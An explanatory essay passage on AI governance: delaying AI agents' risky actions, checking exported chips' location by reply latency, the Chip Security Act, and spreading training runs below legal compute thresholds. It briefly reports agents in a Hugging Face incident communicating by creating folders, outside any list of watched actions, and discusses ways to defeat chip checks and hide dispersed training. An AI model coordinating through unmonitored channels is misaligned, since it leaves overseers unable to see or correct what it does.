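No US or EU law sets a maximum speed for AI. Financial regulation has a small precedent for deliberate delay. In 2016 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a stock exchange, IEX, that delays orders by 0.35 milliseconds by sending them through a coil of about 60 kilometres of fibre. The delay makes it harder for very fast traders to exploit slower ones.

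The stock exchange delays traders' actions without slowing their thinking, and a rule for AI could do the same. An agent could reason at full speed but have to wait an hour before transferring money or changing another company's system. Supervisors would have time to review the riskiest actions, and most of the work would stay fast. But somebody would have to list the dangerous actions in advance, and could miss some. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents communicated by creating folders, which few people would have put on such a list.

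### Checking a chip's location by the travel time of its replies

Export controls fail if somebody resells the chips to a forbidden country. The delay of messages offers a way to check, because no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

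In fibre, light travels 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to go both ways, so

distance ≤ 100 kilometres × reply time in milliseconds

A reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. To allow for faster links, such as radio or hollow-core fibre, the inspector should use the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit to 750 kilometres. Using several servers in different places narrows the area further.

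Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Singapore. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so any answer within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip, or at least its key, isn't in China.

A late answer proves much less, because a busy network or a slow signature could also cause the delay. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance. That hardly matters in Singapore, but Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer in under a millisecond to rule out a location in China.

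In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require checks on exported AI chips. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Eastland reports that congressional leaders have since approved it for the defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026.

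The bill doesn't require the reply-time check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead, and that the March version gives the department up to a year to impose a requirement. If inspections were predictable, a company could bring chips back or hide them before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection follows from the bill's text.

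The chip industry's main objection is technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster supports the bill and has no written confirmation, and Nvidia did not comment.

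The method is simple, but protecting the key is hard. A smuggler who extracted it could put it in a small device in Singapore that answers in place of a chip in China. A tamper-resistant chip would make extraction expensive, and smugglers would have to repeat it for thousands of chips. The check also can't show who is using the chip. A customer in China could rent it over the internet with only a few tens of milliseconds of added delay per request.

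### Training spread out below the legal thresholds

Several laws apply to a model only if its training used more than a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies above 10^26 operations, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

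These laws count a run's total computing, so splitting the run over many sites doesn't exempt it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 could miss computing that was split up this way. It required companies to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s. A company with 20,000 of these chips at each of ten sites would have had twice that capacity without having to report any of the clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

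The more serious objection to the present thresholds is that regulators may never learn of a training run spread over many sites. About 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. At a single site they would draw some 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company. Spread over 50 sites, they would draw less than 1 megawatt per site, about as much as many ordinary data centres use.

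However, developers lose some computing when they spread training across distant sites. If the loss that Epoch AI found with eight sites grows steadily with each doubling of the number of sites, 50 sites would waste about half the computing. A dispersed run that reaches 10^26 operations would then produce a model about as good as one trained at a single site with 5 × 10^25.

Open training runs over the internet are still below the thresholds. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. If such runs keep growing 20-fold a year, they will reach 10^25 operations in about one year and 10^26 in just under two. Regulators would then also have to decide who is responsible for a model trained by volunteers in many countries.

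Location checks could show regulators where large numbers of chips are, even if no single site stands out. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities or number of users, even if its training stayed below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. This works for released models, but a developer who trained a model in secret and used it only internally would be much harder to catch.
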